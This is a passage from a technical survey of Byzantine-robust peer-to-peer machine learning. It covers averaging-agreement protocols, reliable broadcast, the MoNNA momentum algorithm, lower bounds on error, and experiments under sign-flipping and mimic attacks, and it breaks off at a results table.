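Because of the converse, anything impossible for averaging agreement is also impossible for learning. If a learning algorithm existed for three asynchronous peers, one of them Byzantine, the peers could run it on the distance losses and reach averaging agreement. No protocol can do that when n ≤ 3f, so the learning algorithm can't exist. By the same argument, the lower limit on C also applies to learning. Farhadkhani gives this limit as 2f/(n − f) for asynchronous networks, so with ten peers, one of them Byzantine, no learning algorithm can guarantee a gradient shorter than about 0.22K.

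These limits apply even to the distance losses, which are convex and have gradients that each peer can compute exactly. Convex losses and noise-free gradients therefore don't help peers get around the limits. A trusted server doesn't help either, as long as the network is asynchronous. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such a server removes the need for agreement on models and may speed up training, but the lower bounds on the error remain.

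In the other direction, every new protocol for averaging agreement gives a new learning algorithm with the same constant. The protocol's designer can study a few rounds of vector exchange and ignore the loss, the batches and the learning rate. The equivalence covers only what accuracy is possible. Training may still take a lot of computation and communication even if one run of the protocol takes little, because LEARN runs it twice per iteration.

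### When all peers draw from the same data

If all honest peers sample from one distribution, they share the same loss and K is zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a shorter algorithm for this case, HOM-LEARN. In each iteration, each peer takes a step with its own gradient, and the peers then run averaging agreement once, with N = 1, on their models but not their gradients. Over 1,000 iterations, this takes 1,000 halvings instead of 9,977. The learning rate can be as high as 1/(2L), 60 times the rate LEARN uses for δ = 0.1.

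The models stay together because nothing except noise pulls them apart. With $\sigma_t^2$ as the variance of the gradients in iteration t, the proof shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta_{t+1})^2\le\Big(\tfrac12+L^2\eta^2\Big)\Delta(\theta_t)^2+4\sigma_t^2\eta^2h .$$

At the highest permitted learning rate, the bracketed factor is 3/4, so apart from the noise, the squared diameter shrinks by at least a quarter in each iteration. As the batches grow, the noise shrinks, and the diameter shrinks with it.

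The final guarantee is also stronger, because the peers can make both the diameter of the models and the gradient at the average model as small as they like. The bound on each is δ, with no term for K. The peers still have to reduce the noise, but instead of increasing the batch size they may be able to use momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi that momentum is enough when the data are identically distributed.

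A small example shows how heterogeneity affects the model that training settles on. Three honest peers have the losses ½θ², ½(θ − 4)² and ½(θ − 8)², so the best common model is θ = 4. Their gradients there are 4, 0 and −4, which cancel. If a Byzantine peer also sends 4, the trimmed mean of the four gradients is 2, and the model moves down from 4. The Byzantine peer can hold the model at 2 by always pretending to have the loss ½θ², which one honest peer really has.

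Now suppose all three honest peers have the loss ½(θ − 4)². At θ = 4 their gradients are all zero, so the trimmed mean is zero whatever the Byzantine peer sends. More data would not have helped in the first case, because the honest gradients there differ even without noise.

HOM-LEARN's theorem does not apply when peers have different data, although the algorithm would not necessarily fail. A rough calculation, assuming a small learning rate and a deterministic agreement protocol, suggests that Byzantine peers could then cause an error of about 2CK in the effective gradient, twice what LEARN allows. Each local step separates the models by up to about ηK, and halving the gap once per iteration leaves about ηK from earlier steps, so the models are up to 2ηK apart when the agreement starts. More halvings per iteration would bring the error closer to CK.

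## Which protocols reach averaging agreement, and how good can any be?

LEARN inherits the averaging constant C of whatever protocol it runs, so a good protocol should have a small C and tolerate many Byzantine nodes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer two protocols. Repeated minimum-diameter averaging has a small constant when few nodes are Byzantine, but it needs n ≥ 6f + 1 nodes. A trimmed mean combined with reliable broadcast needs only n ≥ 3f + 1, the fewest possible in an asynchronous network, but it sends many more messages and usually has a larger proven constant.

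### Repeated minimum-diameter averaging

In each round, every node sends its vector to all the others, waits until it has q vectors, including its own, and then replaces its vector with their minimum-diameter average. The calculations below use the largest safe quorum, q = n − f, which equals h.

Nothing stops Byzantine nodes from equivocating, so the honest nodes have to outweigh them by a wide margin. Any two honest nodes each average a group of n − 2f vectors. Up to f vectors in each group may be Byzantine. These lie within the honest diameter Δ of the honest vectors in their group, so a Byzantine vector in one group can be up to 2Δ away from one in the other. Each group may also contain up to 2f honest vectors that the other lacks, and those differ by at most Δ. Adding up the differences gives 4fΔ, and dividing by the size of the group gives

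$$\Delta_{\text{after}} \le \frac{4f}{n-2f}\,\Delta_{\text{before}} .$$

The factor is below 1 only if n > 6f. With seven nodes and f = 1, it is 0.8, so halving the diameter takes four rounds. With 100 nodes and f = 5, it is 0.22, so one round is enough.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the protocol fails with fewer nodes. Suppose there are six nodes, and the five honest ones hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The adversary delays one of the 1s to the two nodes at −1 and sends them −1.96 instead, so they each have −1.96, −1, −1, 0 and 1. The four values with the smallest range are the lowest four, so both nodes move to their average, −0.99. A symmetric attack on the two nodes at 1 moves them to 0.99. The diameter falls only from 2 to 1.98, and the adversary can make it shrink even more slowly by sending a value closer to −2. Since the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the adversary can always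 prevent the nodes from halving their diameter within those rounds.

The averaging constant for n > 6f is

$$C=\frac{f(3h-2f)}{h(h-f)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\frac{4f}{n-2f}} .$$

The first fraction limits how far the average can move in one round, as a multiple of the diameter. It is close to 3f/h when f is small, because a node's group may contain f Byzantine vectors and leave out 2f honest ones. The second fraction adds up the shifts in later rounds, which shrink with the diameter. For 100 nodes and f = 5, the average moves by at most 0.16 times the diameter in the first round and 0.21 times over all rounds.

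Finding the group with the smallest diameter takes time that grows exponentially with q when f is a fixed share of the nodes. With q = 95 and f = 5, a node has about 58 million groups to compare in every round. It can avoid this search by comparing each vector with its own, but that method is proven only for n ≥ 7f + 1.

### Making every node commit to one vector

The other protocol deals with equivocation before any averaging starts. Its main tool is reliable broadcast, for which the standard method is Gabriel Bracha's from 1987. For each vector, the nodes do the following:

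1. The sender sends its vector to everyone.
2. A node that receives the vector sends an echo of it to everyone. It echoes only one vector per sender in each round.
3. A node that has matching echoes from more than (n + f)/2 nodes sends everyone a "ready" message for that vector.
4. A node that has matching ready messages from f + 1 nodes sends one too, even if it is short of echoes.
5. A node accepts the vector once it has matching ready messages from 2f + 1 nodes.

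Two different vectors can't both collect enough echoes. Any two groups of more than (n + f)/2 nodes have more than f members in common, so at least one honest node would have to echo both vectors. If one honest node accepts a vector, all honest nodes eventually do, because at least f + 1 of the ready messages it received came from honest nodes, which also sent them to everyone else.

Suppose that one of four nodes, D, is Byzantine and sends 0.8 to A and B but 1.3 to C. A node accepts a value only if it has three echoes, and 1.3 can get only two, from C and D. If D also echoes 0.8, that value has three echoes, and C accepts it despite having received 1.3. If D echoes nothing, 0.8 has only the echoes from A and B, so no node accepts a value from D.

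Reliable broadcast alone doesn't ensure that honest nodes work with similar collections of vectors. If each node went ahead after accepting n − f vectors, two nodes might have only n − 2f in common. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore add the witness mechanism of Abraham, Amit and Dolev:

1. Each node broadcasts its vector reliably and waits until it has accepted n − f vectors.
2. It sends everyone a list of the nodes whose vectors it has accepted.
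3. It counts another node as a witness once it has itself accepted every vector on that node's list.
4. When it has n − f witnesses, it goes ahead with all the vectors it has accepted.

Two honest nodes have at least n − 2f witnesses in common. This is more than f, so at least one shared witness is honest and sent both nodes the same list. Both have therefore accepted the same n − f vectors. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) uses a stronger version called Gather, which adds another exchange of lists so that all honest nodes, not just each pair, share a common set of n − f vectors.

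This protection uses much more bandwidth if every message carries the full vector. With ten peers, one round of minimum-diameter averaging takes 90 transfers, while ten reliable broadcasts take 1,890. For ResNet18, that is 4 GB versus 84 GB. Echoing hashes instead of full vectors would remove most of the difference, as it does for replicated servers, but the extra message delays would remain.

### Trimmed mean over reliable broadcast

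Once a node has its collection, it uses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean as its vector for the next round. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the whole protocol RB-TM.

All the values that remain after trimming lie within the honest range. Of the n − f vectors that two nodes share, trimming removes at most 2f in any coordinate, so at least n − 3f values enter both averages. Each node averages at most n − 2f values, so at most f of them are missing from the other node's average. The range of the honest values therefore shrinks to at most f/(n − 2f) of its width in every coordinate. This fraction is 1/2 with 4 nodes and f = 1, and 1/18 with 100 nodes and f = 5. With 31 nodes and f = 10 it is 10/11, so progress is slow near the limit of n = 3f + 1.

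The price is a larger averaging constant, for which El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the bound

$$C=\frac{4f}{\sqrt h} .$$

For 100 nodes and f = 5, this constant is 2.05, ten times that of minimum-diameter averaging. The proof first shows that, in each coordinate, the outputs differ from the honest average by at most 2f/h times the honest range. It then combines the ranges of all coordinates into one length and bounds that length by 2√h times the diameter. The length can exceed the diameter because vectors that are close together can still have a wide range in many coordinates, if each node is the outlier in different ones.

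The bound is probably too pessimistic. The combined length is at most √(h − 1) times the diameter, because the squared range of a coordinate is at most twice the sum of the squared distances from its mean. This halves the constant, to 1.02 in the example. The growth with √h may also come more from the proof than from the protocol. In terms of the coefficient κ of Allouah and colleagues, the trimmed mean's squared error is about f/n times the honest variance when few nodes are Byzantine. A round in which every honest vector arrives can therefore move the average by only about √(f/n) times the diameter, however many nodes there are.

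### How small can the constant be?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive their limits from what they call the quasi-unanimity lemma. Suppose a node holds x and hears from q nodes, itself included, of which at least q − f report x. The remaining nodes it heard from, at most f, may all be Byzantine, and the silent nodes may be honest but slow, and also hold x. In that case the honest diameter is zero, and averaging agreement doesn't allow the honest nodes to move away from x. Since the node can't rule this case out, it must output x.

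Ten nodes with f = 1 show how this limits C. Seven honest nodes hold 0 and two hold 1. The Byzantine node behaves exactly like an honest node that holds 0, and the adversary delays all messages from one of the two nodes at 1. Each node at 0 now hears eight 0s and a single 1, so it must output 0. The agreement condition then pulls the two remaining nodes towards 0 as well. But the honest average was 2/9 and the diameter was 1, so C is at least 2/9. In general, no asynchronous protocol can achieve a constant below

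$$\frac{h+2f-q}{h},$$

which is 2f/h for the largest quorum. Honest nodes may have to ignore f honest vectors because they are late and f more because they look Byzantine. A node that waits for fewer messages only makes this worse.

The same reasoning rules out any protocol for n ≤ 3f. There are then at most 2f honest nodes, which the adversary can split into two groups of at most f. One group holds 0 and the other holds 1. The adversary delays all messages between the groups, while the Byzantine nodes report 0 to one and 1 to the other. Everyone in the first group hears nothing but 0, and the silent nodes are few enough to be Byzantine, so these nodes must output 0. The others must output 1, and the diameter hasn't shrunk. (The published proof has the Byzantine nodes force one arbitrary vector on everybody. That goes too far, because a node that holds a different vector knows that its own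 is honest.)

| | 7 nodes, f = 1 | 10 nodes, f = 1 | 100 nodes, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any protocol | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.105 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2.67 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| RB-TM, as published | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |

Minimum-diameter averaging is within a factor of about two of the lower bound in the last column, and the factor approaches 3/2 as f/n goes to zero. It loses this advantage near its limit of n = 6f + 1, where the diameter shrinks so slowly that the shifts add up over many rounds. With seven nodes, even the published bound for RB-TM is better.

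### What synchrony changes

In a synchronous network, all honest vectors arrive in time, so minimum-diameter averaging needs only n ≥ 4f + 1. For 100 nodes and f = 5, its constant falls from 0.21 to 0.125, and the lower bound on this constant halves to f/h, or 0.053.

For the trimmed mean, El-Mhamdi and colleagues require n ≥ 2f + 1 in a synchronous network. But *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) calls n > 3f optimal even under synchrony. Both can be correct if they rest on different assumptions. With only an honest majority, preventing equivocation requires unforgeable signatures, as it does for interactive consistency. To use signatures, the nodes must know one another's public keys. *Giskard* (2026), a protocol for private and robust aggregation among peers, assumes a synchronous network and a system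 for distributing these keys.

### What the protocols cost in practice

El-Mhamdi and colleagues implemented LEARN and HOM-LEARN, its shorter version for identically distributed data, with the Garfield library and PyTorch. They ran each with both agreement protocols and compared them with peers that simply average everyone's updates. Each machine had two graphics processors and fast network connections, and they set f to 1.

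With ten nodes, HOM-LEARN with minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging. LEARN's slowdown was almost three times as large, because it also has to reach agreement on the gradients. RB-TM slowed training by slightly more than a factor of ten, and its LEARN version was about twice as slow as its HOM-LEARN version. The slowdown was greatest for small models. Plain averaging leaves much of the network idle when messages are small, so extra rounds slow training more than they do with large models, which already fill the network.

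In another test, seven nodes trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and every version's accuracy followed roughly the same path as with plain averaging. These tests measured only overhead and normal convergence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report no tests under attack, so the results don't show how well either protocol resists one.

### Aiming for the geometric median

Cambus, Melnyk, Milentijević and Schmid asked in 2025 whether peers would do better to agree on a vector close to the geometric median of the honest vectors, which outliers affect less than the average. They judge a protocol by the distance from its output to the true honest median, divided by the radius of the smallest ball containing all the possible medians. Cambus and Melnyk had earlier used the same ratio with averages instead of medians.

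By this measure, the safe area can perform arbitrarily badly. In the earlier example with ten nodes, eight vectors were close to u, two were 0, and the safe area contained only 0. Every group of nine includes at least seven vectors near u. The geometric median lies close to the point where most vectors cluster, so every possible median is almost equal to u. The ball's radius is therefore close to zero, while the output, 0, is about the length of u away. Moving the eight vectors closer together increases the ratio without limit.

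Krum has no bounded ratio either, but the proof is less informative about its quality. If the Byzantine nodes send nothing, only one group of n − f vectors exists, so the ball shrinks to a single point. Krum returns one of the input vectors, which is usually not exactly the geometric median. Even a tiny error then makes the ratio infinite.

A more natural idea is to choose the group with the smallest diameter, as before, but take its geometric median instead of its average. The nodes may then never converge. Suppose two of ten nodes are Byzantine, and four honest nodes are at 0 and four at 1. One Byzantine node sends 0 only to the nodes at 0, and the other sends 1 only to the nodes at 1. Each node at 0 then has five 0s and four 1s, and must choose eight of these values. Every choice has a diameter of 1, so the node may drop a 1. The median of the remaining five 0s and three 1s is 0, so the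 node keeps its value. The nodes at 1 can keep theirs for the same reason, and the same thing can happen in every round.

With averages, the two groups would have moved to 3/8 and 5/8. The attack also works against the simple two-round broadcast that Melnyk describes for synchronous networks, where a node accepts a vector if at least n − f nodes report receiving it. This broadcast prevents honest nodes from accepting conflicting vectors, but Byzantine nodes can still make some honest nodes accept a vector that others do not.

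### The hyperbox algorithm

To guarantee convergence, Cambus and colleagues adapt the box algorithm of Cambus and Melnyk. In each round, a node that has received m vectors does the following:

1. In every coordinate, discard the m − (n − f) lowest and highest values. The remaining ranges form a box that lies within the honest ranges.
2. Compute the geometric median of every group of n − f vectors, and find the smallest box that contains all these medians.
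3. Move to the midpoint of the region where the two boxes overlap.

The boxes always overlap, and the longest side of the box around the honest vectors at least halves in each round. The ratio is at most 2√d, the same as for averages, because both the output and the true median lie in the box of possible medians. No side of that box is longer than the ball's diameter, so its diagonal is at most √d times the diameter, or 2√d radii.

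With 100 nodes and f = 5, the algorithm also requires a node that receives all the vectors to compute about 75 million medians per round, each by an iterative method.

### How the ratio differs from the averaging constant

C measures the error relative to the diameter of the honest vectors, while the ratio measures it relative to the uncertainty about which vectors are honest. Either can be the more demanding measure, depending on the inputs.

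Suppose ten nodes are computing the average of the honest nodes' values. Five honest nodes hold 0, four hold 1, and the Byzantine node sends 0. Leaving out one value at a time gives possible honest averages of 3/9 and 4/9, so the smallest interval containing them has radius 1/18. An output of 0 is eight radii from the true average of 4/9, and the honest average would not be 0 whichever node were Byzantine. The output still satisfies averaging agreement with C = 1/2, because the honest diameter is 1 and the error of 4/9 is less than half of that.

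If the Byzantine node sends 1,000, the possible averages run from 0.44 to about 111.6, and the centre of the ball is 56. That output has a ratio of 1, the best any rule can guarantee, but no useful averaging constant would allow it. A good ratio therefore protects honest nodes only when combined with a limit on where the output may lie.

Cambus and colleagues study these combinations in their 2025 paper on centroids (averages). Their bounds are for a trusted server, but they also hold for synchronous peers who first reach exact agreement on everyone's vectors.

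| Condition on the output | Best ratio that a rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| If all nodes are honest and hold the same vector, the output is that vector | 1 |
| If all honest nodes hold the same vector, the output is that vector | 2 |
| The output lies in the box around the honest vectors | At most 2√min(n, d) |
| The output lies in the honest convex hull | About 2d, if n > (d + 1)f |

Minimum-diameter averaging achieves the 2 in the second row because its output is one of the possible averages. The main new result is in the third row, where the number of nodes now replaces the dimension when there are fewer nodes than dimensions. For ten nodes and a million parameters, this improves the box algorithm's guarantee from 2,000 to 6.3. The paper states the matching lower bound inconsistently, but the proof supports √(½·min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d)), which is 2.1 for ten nodes with f = 1. For the convex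 hull, the proof of the upper bound gives 2d + 1 rather than the 2d stated in the lemma.

### Ten clients under a sign-flipping attack

Both 2025 papers test their rules on ten clients, where the Byzantine clients flip the sign of what they send. Both papers use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the geometric-median paper also uses CIFAR-10. When the data differ mildly between clients, most clients hold 10% of each digit's images, while one holds 5% and another 15%. When they differ extremely, each client has images of at most two of the ten digits.

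The only peer-to-peer results are for MNIST. With mildly different data, Cambus and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

| Rule | One Byzantine peer | Two Byzantine peers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter, then average | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Box algorithm for the average | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Minimum diameter, then geometric median | 77.8% | 65%, unstable |
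| Box algorithm for the geometric median | 78.8% | 62% |

With a central server and one Byzantine client, all four rules exceeded 91% accuracy on the same kind of data. Removing the server lowered even the best rule's accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. When the clients' data differed extremely, none of the rules worked without the server.

This experiment doesn't show that averaging agreement fails in practice. Its peers agreed only on gradients, whereas LEARN also runs an agreement on the models to limit drift. Cambus and colleagues saw that after 100 rounds some local models had learned well and others had not, which is consistent with drift. The geometric median may have kept the gradients closer to something useful for all peers. The cycling attack didn't appear, but the experiment's attackers flipped signs, which is not an attempt to produce it.

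On CIFAR-10, where a server did the aggregation, the four rules reached over 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for multi-Krum and 55% for Krum. Krum also did badly on MNIST when the clients' data differed extremely, because it selects one client's gradient, which can't represent ten clients that each hold images of only two digits.

The experiments in the centroid paper by Cambus and colleagues also used a server, and they show that a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean better training. The centre of the ball has the best possible ratio, but it needed 40,000 rounds to exceed 77% accuracy with no attack. Minimum-diameter averaging and the box algorithm were much faster. When the clients' data differed extremely, minimum-diameter averaging reached 82% accuracy with one attacker, and the box algorithm reached 76%. With two attackers, the box algorithm still reached 57%, but minimum-diameter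 averaging became unstable. With three, both failed. When clients sent whole models instead of gradients, a single attacker stopped minimum-diameter averaging from converging even on identically distributed data.

### Protocols from 2026

The newest protocols use balls instead of boxes. Melnyk's BallMidpoint keeps the convex hull condition and moves each node to the centre of the smallest ball around its safe area. Each round shrinks the radius of the smallest ball enclosing the honest vectors to at most 1/√2 of its previous value, in both synchronous and asynchronous networks. The best earlier method guaranteed only that the diameter would shrink to √(7/8) of its previous value each round, so reducing the diameter by a factor of 1,024 now takes 21 rounds instead of 104. However, BallMidpoint still needs more than (d + 2)f nodes in an asynchronous network, which rules it out for large models.

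Milentijević and Schmid drop the convex-hull requirement to avoid its dependence on the dimension. They instead require every output to lie within c radii of the centre of the smallest ball containing the honest inputs. Their protocol achieves c = √6 ≈ 2.45 in a synchronous network with n > 3f, and c = 2√10 ≈ 6.3 in an asynchronous one with n > 4f. For minimum-diameter averaging, they derive c = 7 and c = 11 respectively. They list its asynchronous requirement as n > 7f because they want the diameter to fall by a fixed factor of 4/5 in each round. This is consistent with the weaker requirement of n > 6f, since the formula 4f/(n − 2f) equals 4/5 at n = 7f.

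These results also imply averaging agreement. The honest average lies in the ball, whose radius is at most 1/√2 of the honest diameter, so C is at most (c + 1)/√2. This bound is about 2.4 in the synchronous case and 5.2 in the asynchronous case, regardless of the number of nodes or parameters. For 100 asynchronous nodes, of which 24 are Byzantine, the published bound for RB-TM is 11, or 5.5 with the tighter calculation above. With only five Byzantine nodes, the new guarantee is worse than both older ones, because it doesn't improve as f/n falls.

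The asynchronous version is also slow. Its radius shrinks by only about 3% per round in the worst case, so with 24 Byzantine nodes out of 100 it needs about 226 rounds to reduce the diameter by a factor of 1,024, compared with about 13 for RB-TM.

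## Can peers learn without computing many more gradients?

LEARN reduces gradient noise by using larger and larger batches, so each peer computes far more gradients than in ordinary training. MoNNA, an algorithm by Farhadkhani and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed and reduces noise with momentum, a running average of a peer's recent gradients. It also drops the separate step in which peers agree on gradients, so they exchange only their models.

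### The algorithm

All honest peers start from the same model. In step t, each honest peer does the following:

1. Compute a gradient $g_t$ at its own model on a batch of its own data.
2. Update its momentum to $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t$, where β lies between 0 and 1.
3. Make a partial update, $\theta_{t+1/2}=\theta_t-\eta m_t$.
4. Send the result to all peers by signed echo broadcast, and wait for n − f − 1 models from others.
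5. Discard the f received models that are farthest from its own, and average the n − 2f that remain, including its own. The average is $\theta_{t+1}$.

The last item is nearest-neighbour averaging, or NNA. When training ends, each peer returns its model from a randomly chosen step.

Signed echo broadcast prevents equivocation more cheaply than Bracha's protocol. The sender signs its vector and sends it to everyone. Each recipient signs the first vector it gets from that sender in that round, and returns only the signature. Once the sender has signatures from more than (n + f)/2 nodes, it sends the collection to everyone, and a recipient accepts the vector if the signatures are valid. As with Bracha's echoes, two different vectors can't both collect enough signatures. (The published threshold is one signature too low when n + f is even. With five nodes and f = 1, a Byzantine sender could get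 two vectors accepted.)

Each full vector travels to each recipient only once, because the replies contain only signatures. But a Byzantine sender can pass the signatures to only some peers, so one honest peer may accept a vector that another never gets. MoNNA tolerates this because its peers already work from different quorums.

In a small example, six peers have models with a single parameter, and f = 1. After their partial updates, the honest peers A to E hold 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Byzantine peer broadcasts −2. Each honest peer waits for four models, so it misses one.

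| Peer | Own value | Received | Discards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | −2, 0, 2, 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | −2, 0, 1, 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | −2, 1, 2, 4 | −2 | 2.5 |
| E | 4 | −2, 1, 2, 3 | −2 | 2.5 |

Four peers discard the Byzantine value, but A keeps it because the honest value 3 is farther from A's own. The range of the honest values still falls from 4 to 2.25, while their average moves from 2 to 1.65.

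### Why each peer starts from its own model

A peer discards f models, so for every Byzantine model it keeps, it must have discarded an honest one that was at least as far away. In the example, A kept −2, at a distance of 2, and discarded 3, at a distance of 3. A Byzantine model can therefore pull a peer no farther than some honest model could have. Peers in the middle of the group are close to the others, so the Byzantine models they keep can cause only small errors. With a rule whose error bound depends on the diameter, every peer's error may be as large as the distance between the two most distant peers allows.

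Any two honest peers also keep mostly the same models. Each selects n − 2f of the n models in circulation, so at most 2f of one peer's selection are missing from the other's. Farhadkhani and colleagues combine these two facts to show that one exchange shrinks the variance of the honest models to at most

$$\frac{8f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$$

of its previous value. This factor is about 0.08 for 100 peers with f = 1, and 0.988 for 11 peers with f = 1. It reaches 1 when n is about 10.9f, which is why the main theorem requires n ≥ 11f. The computation is light: a peer measures n − f − 1 distances and sorts them, so it avoids the exponential search of minimum-diameter averaging.

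The proof needs only two properties of the exchange, which Farhadkhani and colleagues call (α, λ)-reduction. Suppose the honest peers enter with vectors $z_i$ and leave with $y_i$. Write Γ for the variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. The exchange must satisfy

$$\Gamma(y)\le\alpha\,\Gamma(z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\bar y-\bar z\|^2\le\lambda\,\Gamma(z).$$

The number α measures contraction and must be below 1, while λ limits the shift of the average, much as κ does for a server's aggregation rule. In the example, the variance falls from 2 to 0.69 and the squared shift is 0.1225, so this exchange is consistent with α = 0.345 and λ = 0.061. For n ≥ 11f, NNA guarantees α = 9.88f/(n − f) and λ = 9f/(n − f) under any attack. Unlike averaging agreement, which lets the caller choose any precision, (α, λ)-reduction guarantees only a single fixed contraction. This is enough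 because the peers repeat the exchange after every step.

### How attackers hide in gradient noise

Suppose MoNNA's peers used plain gradients instead of momentum. Write σ² for the variance of the noise in one gradient. Even if all honest models were identical before a step, their partial updates would differ by η times the differences between their gradients, so the variance of the models would be roughly η²(σ² + ζ²). Byzantine peers could then shift the average model by up to η√(λ(σ² + ζ²)). A correct step has length η times the gradient, so this shift amounts to a gradient error with a squared size of λ(σ² + ζ²). The learning rate has cancelled out, which means that smaller steps don't help. With leftover differences from earlier steps included, the squared gradient norm after T steps is of the order of

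$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{nT}}+\frac{\lambda(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

Longer training removes only the left-hand term. Larger batches would reduce σ², but then each peer would have to compute more gradients.

This problem remains even with a trusted server. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) studied memoryless methods, which treat each step's gradients as an unlabelled collection and ignore who sent what in the past. The usual medians, the trimmed mean and Krum are all memoryless. The paper proves that for any memoryless method there is a bowl-shaped loss on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of (f/n)σ²/μ, where μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. This holds even if all workers have the same data.

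This example shows why memory matters. Suppose 100 workers have the same data, and the server receives about five gradients of 1 and ninety-five of 0 in every step. The true gradient may be 0, with no noise, while ten Byzantine workers send the 1s and vary how many they send to imitate chance. Or all the workers may be honest, with noise turning each gradient into a 1 with probability 5%, so that the true gradient is 0.05. A memoryless rule can't distinguish these cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

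Now suppose the workers send their momentum, with β = 0.99. If the true gradient is 0, the ninety honest workers send exactly 0, whatever the Byzantine workers do. If all the workers are honest, nearly all of them send a value close to 0.05, because the 1s have moved from worker to worker. In both cases, the server only has to follow the majority.

This depends on the same workers being Byzantine in every step. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group could be Byzantine in each step, their lower bound would apply to every algorithm, including those with memory.

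### Momentum and drift feed each other

Momentum reduces the noise variance from σ² to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With β = 0.99, this is σ²/199, so a peer gets about the same noise reduction as from a batch 199 times as large, without computing extra gradients.

The disadvantage is that momentum contains old gradients. With β = 0.99, the gradients in it are 99 steps old on average, and the model has moved since. The theorem accounts for this by setting β = √(1 − 12ηL), where L is the smoothness constant. β is higher when the learning rate η is lower, because the model then moves more slowly and old gradients stay accurate for longer.

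A trusted server keeps one model, so the lag is the only complication. Among peers, momentum can also make drift worse. Honest peers with different models compute different gradients, so their momentum vectors diverge. These vectors then push the models farther apart over many steps, because momentum fades slowly.

Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a small learning rate keeps this loop under control. Differences between models add to the variance of the momentum vectors by a multiple of L². Differences between momentum vectors add to the variance of the models by a multiple of η². One trip around the loop thus multiplies a disturbance by something proportional to η²L², while each exchange shrinks the model variance by a factor of α. The contraction wins if

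$$\eta\le\frac{1-\alpha}{L\sqrt{27\alpha(1+\alpha)}} .$$

The variance of the models then never exceeds

$$\frac{18\alpha(1+\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,\eta^2\left(\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2+3\zeta^2\right).$$

Like the proof for LEARN, the rest of this proof follows the average model. But the loss of that model may rise for a while when the momentum points in an outdated direction, so the proof tracks the loss plus 1/(4L) times the squared gap between the average momentum and the average true gradient. Apart from error terms that the bounds above control, this sum falls at every step by at least η/4 times the squared gradient norm.

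### What the theorem guarantees

For n ≥ 11f and one exchange per step, each honest peer ends with a model whose expected squared gradient norm is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2(1+f)}{nT}}+\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 .$$

MoNNA's guarantee covers each peer's own model, while LEARN's theorem covers the average model and the distance between models. Like LEARN, MoNNA works in an asynchronous network with non-convex losses and different data on each peer.

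Without Byzantine peers, the noise term would be √(σ²/(nT)). To make up for the factor 1 + f, each peer must compute 1 + f times as many gradients, or three times as many if f = 2. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can do better. The best known algorithms with a trusted server have an overhead of the same order.

MoNNA's advantage over LEARN grows with the precision required. To halve the part of the error that training can remove, a MoNNA peer needs four times as many gradients, and a LEARN peer about 32 times as many. However, adding peers stops helping if the number of Byzantine peers grows in proportion. With 110 peers and f = 10, the noise term is the same as for ten peers that are all honest.

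The hidden constants are very large near the limit. At n = 11f, an exchange may reduce the variance by only 1.2%, and the theorem's formula then allows a squared gradient norm of about 33 million times ζ². The learning rate can be at most about 0.0017/L. With 100 peers and f = 1, the multiple of ζ² is still about 134, even though f/n is only 0.01. The theorem correctly describes how the error depends on T, n and f, but its constants are of little use for predicting a particular system's accuracy.

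MoNNA can also tolerate any f below n/5. The proof for this case uses the diameter, which each exchange reduces to at most 3f/(n − 2f) of its previous value. This fraction is below 1 only if n > 5f. Deriving a variance bound from the diameter bound requires several exchanges per step, and their number grows with log n. The gradient overhead also rises from 1 + f to (1 + f)², and the error from heterogeneity rises from (f/n)ζ² to (f²/n)ζ².

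### The error that nobody can remove

More training, larger batches and momentum all leave an error of order (f/n)ζ². *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid this error, because honest peers can't always tell an attacker from an honest peer with unusual data.

Suppose there are ten peers, and at most one is Byzantine. Nine behave as if their loss were ½θ², and the tenth, J, behaves as if its loss were ½(θ − 9)².

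If J is Byzantine and has made up its data, the nine honest peers all have the loss ½θ², and the best model is θ = 0. But J may be honest, and one of the other nine may be Byzantine and only pretending to have the loss ½θ². The honest peers are then J and the remaining eight, and their average loss is lowest at θ = 1.

The messages are the same in both situations, so any algorithm must return the same model in both. The safest choice is θ = 0.5, which leaves a gradient of length 0.5 in both. If J is honest, ζ² is 8, so the squared gradient of 0.25 equals ζ²/32. The same construction for general n and f gives ζ²f/(4(n − 2f)), which is of the order of (f/n)ζ².

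Memory doesn't help here, because J sends the same unusual gradients at every step whether or not it is honest. Momentum can average out noise because noise affects different peers at different times.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the idea into an attack called mimic, in which all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. No filter can single them out, since they send exactly what an honest worker sends. The attack gives that worker's data too much weight. With a trusted server and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, they measured these accuracies on MNIST:

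| Rule | Same data on all workers | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
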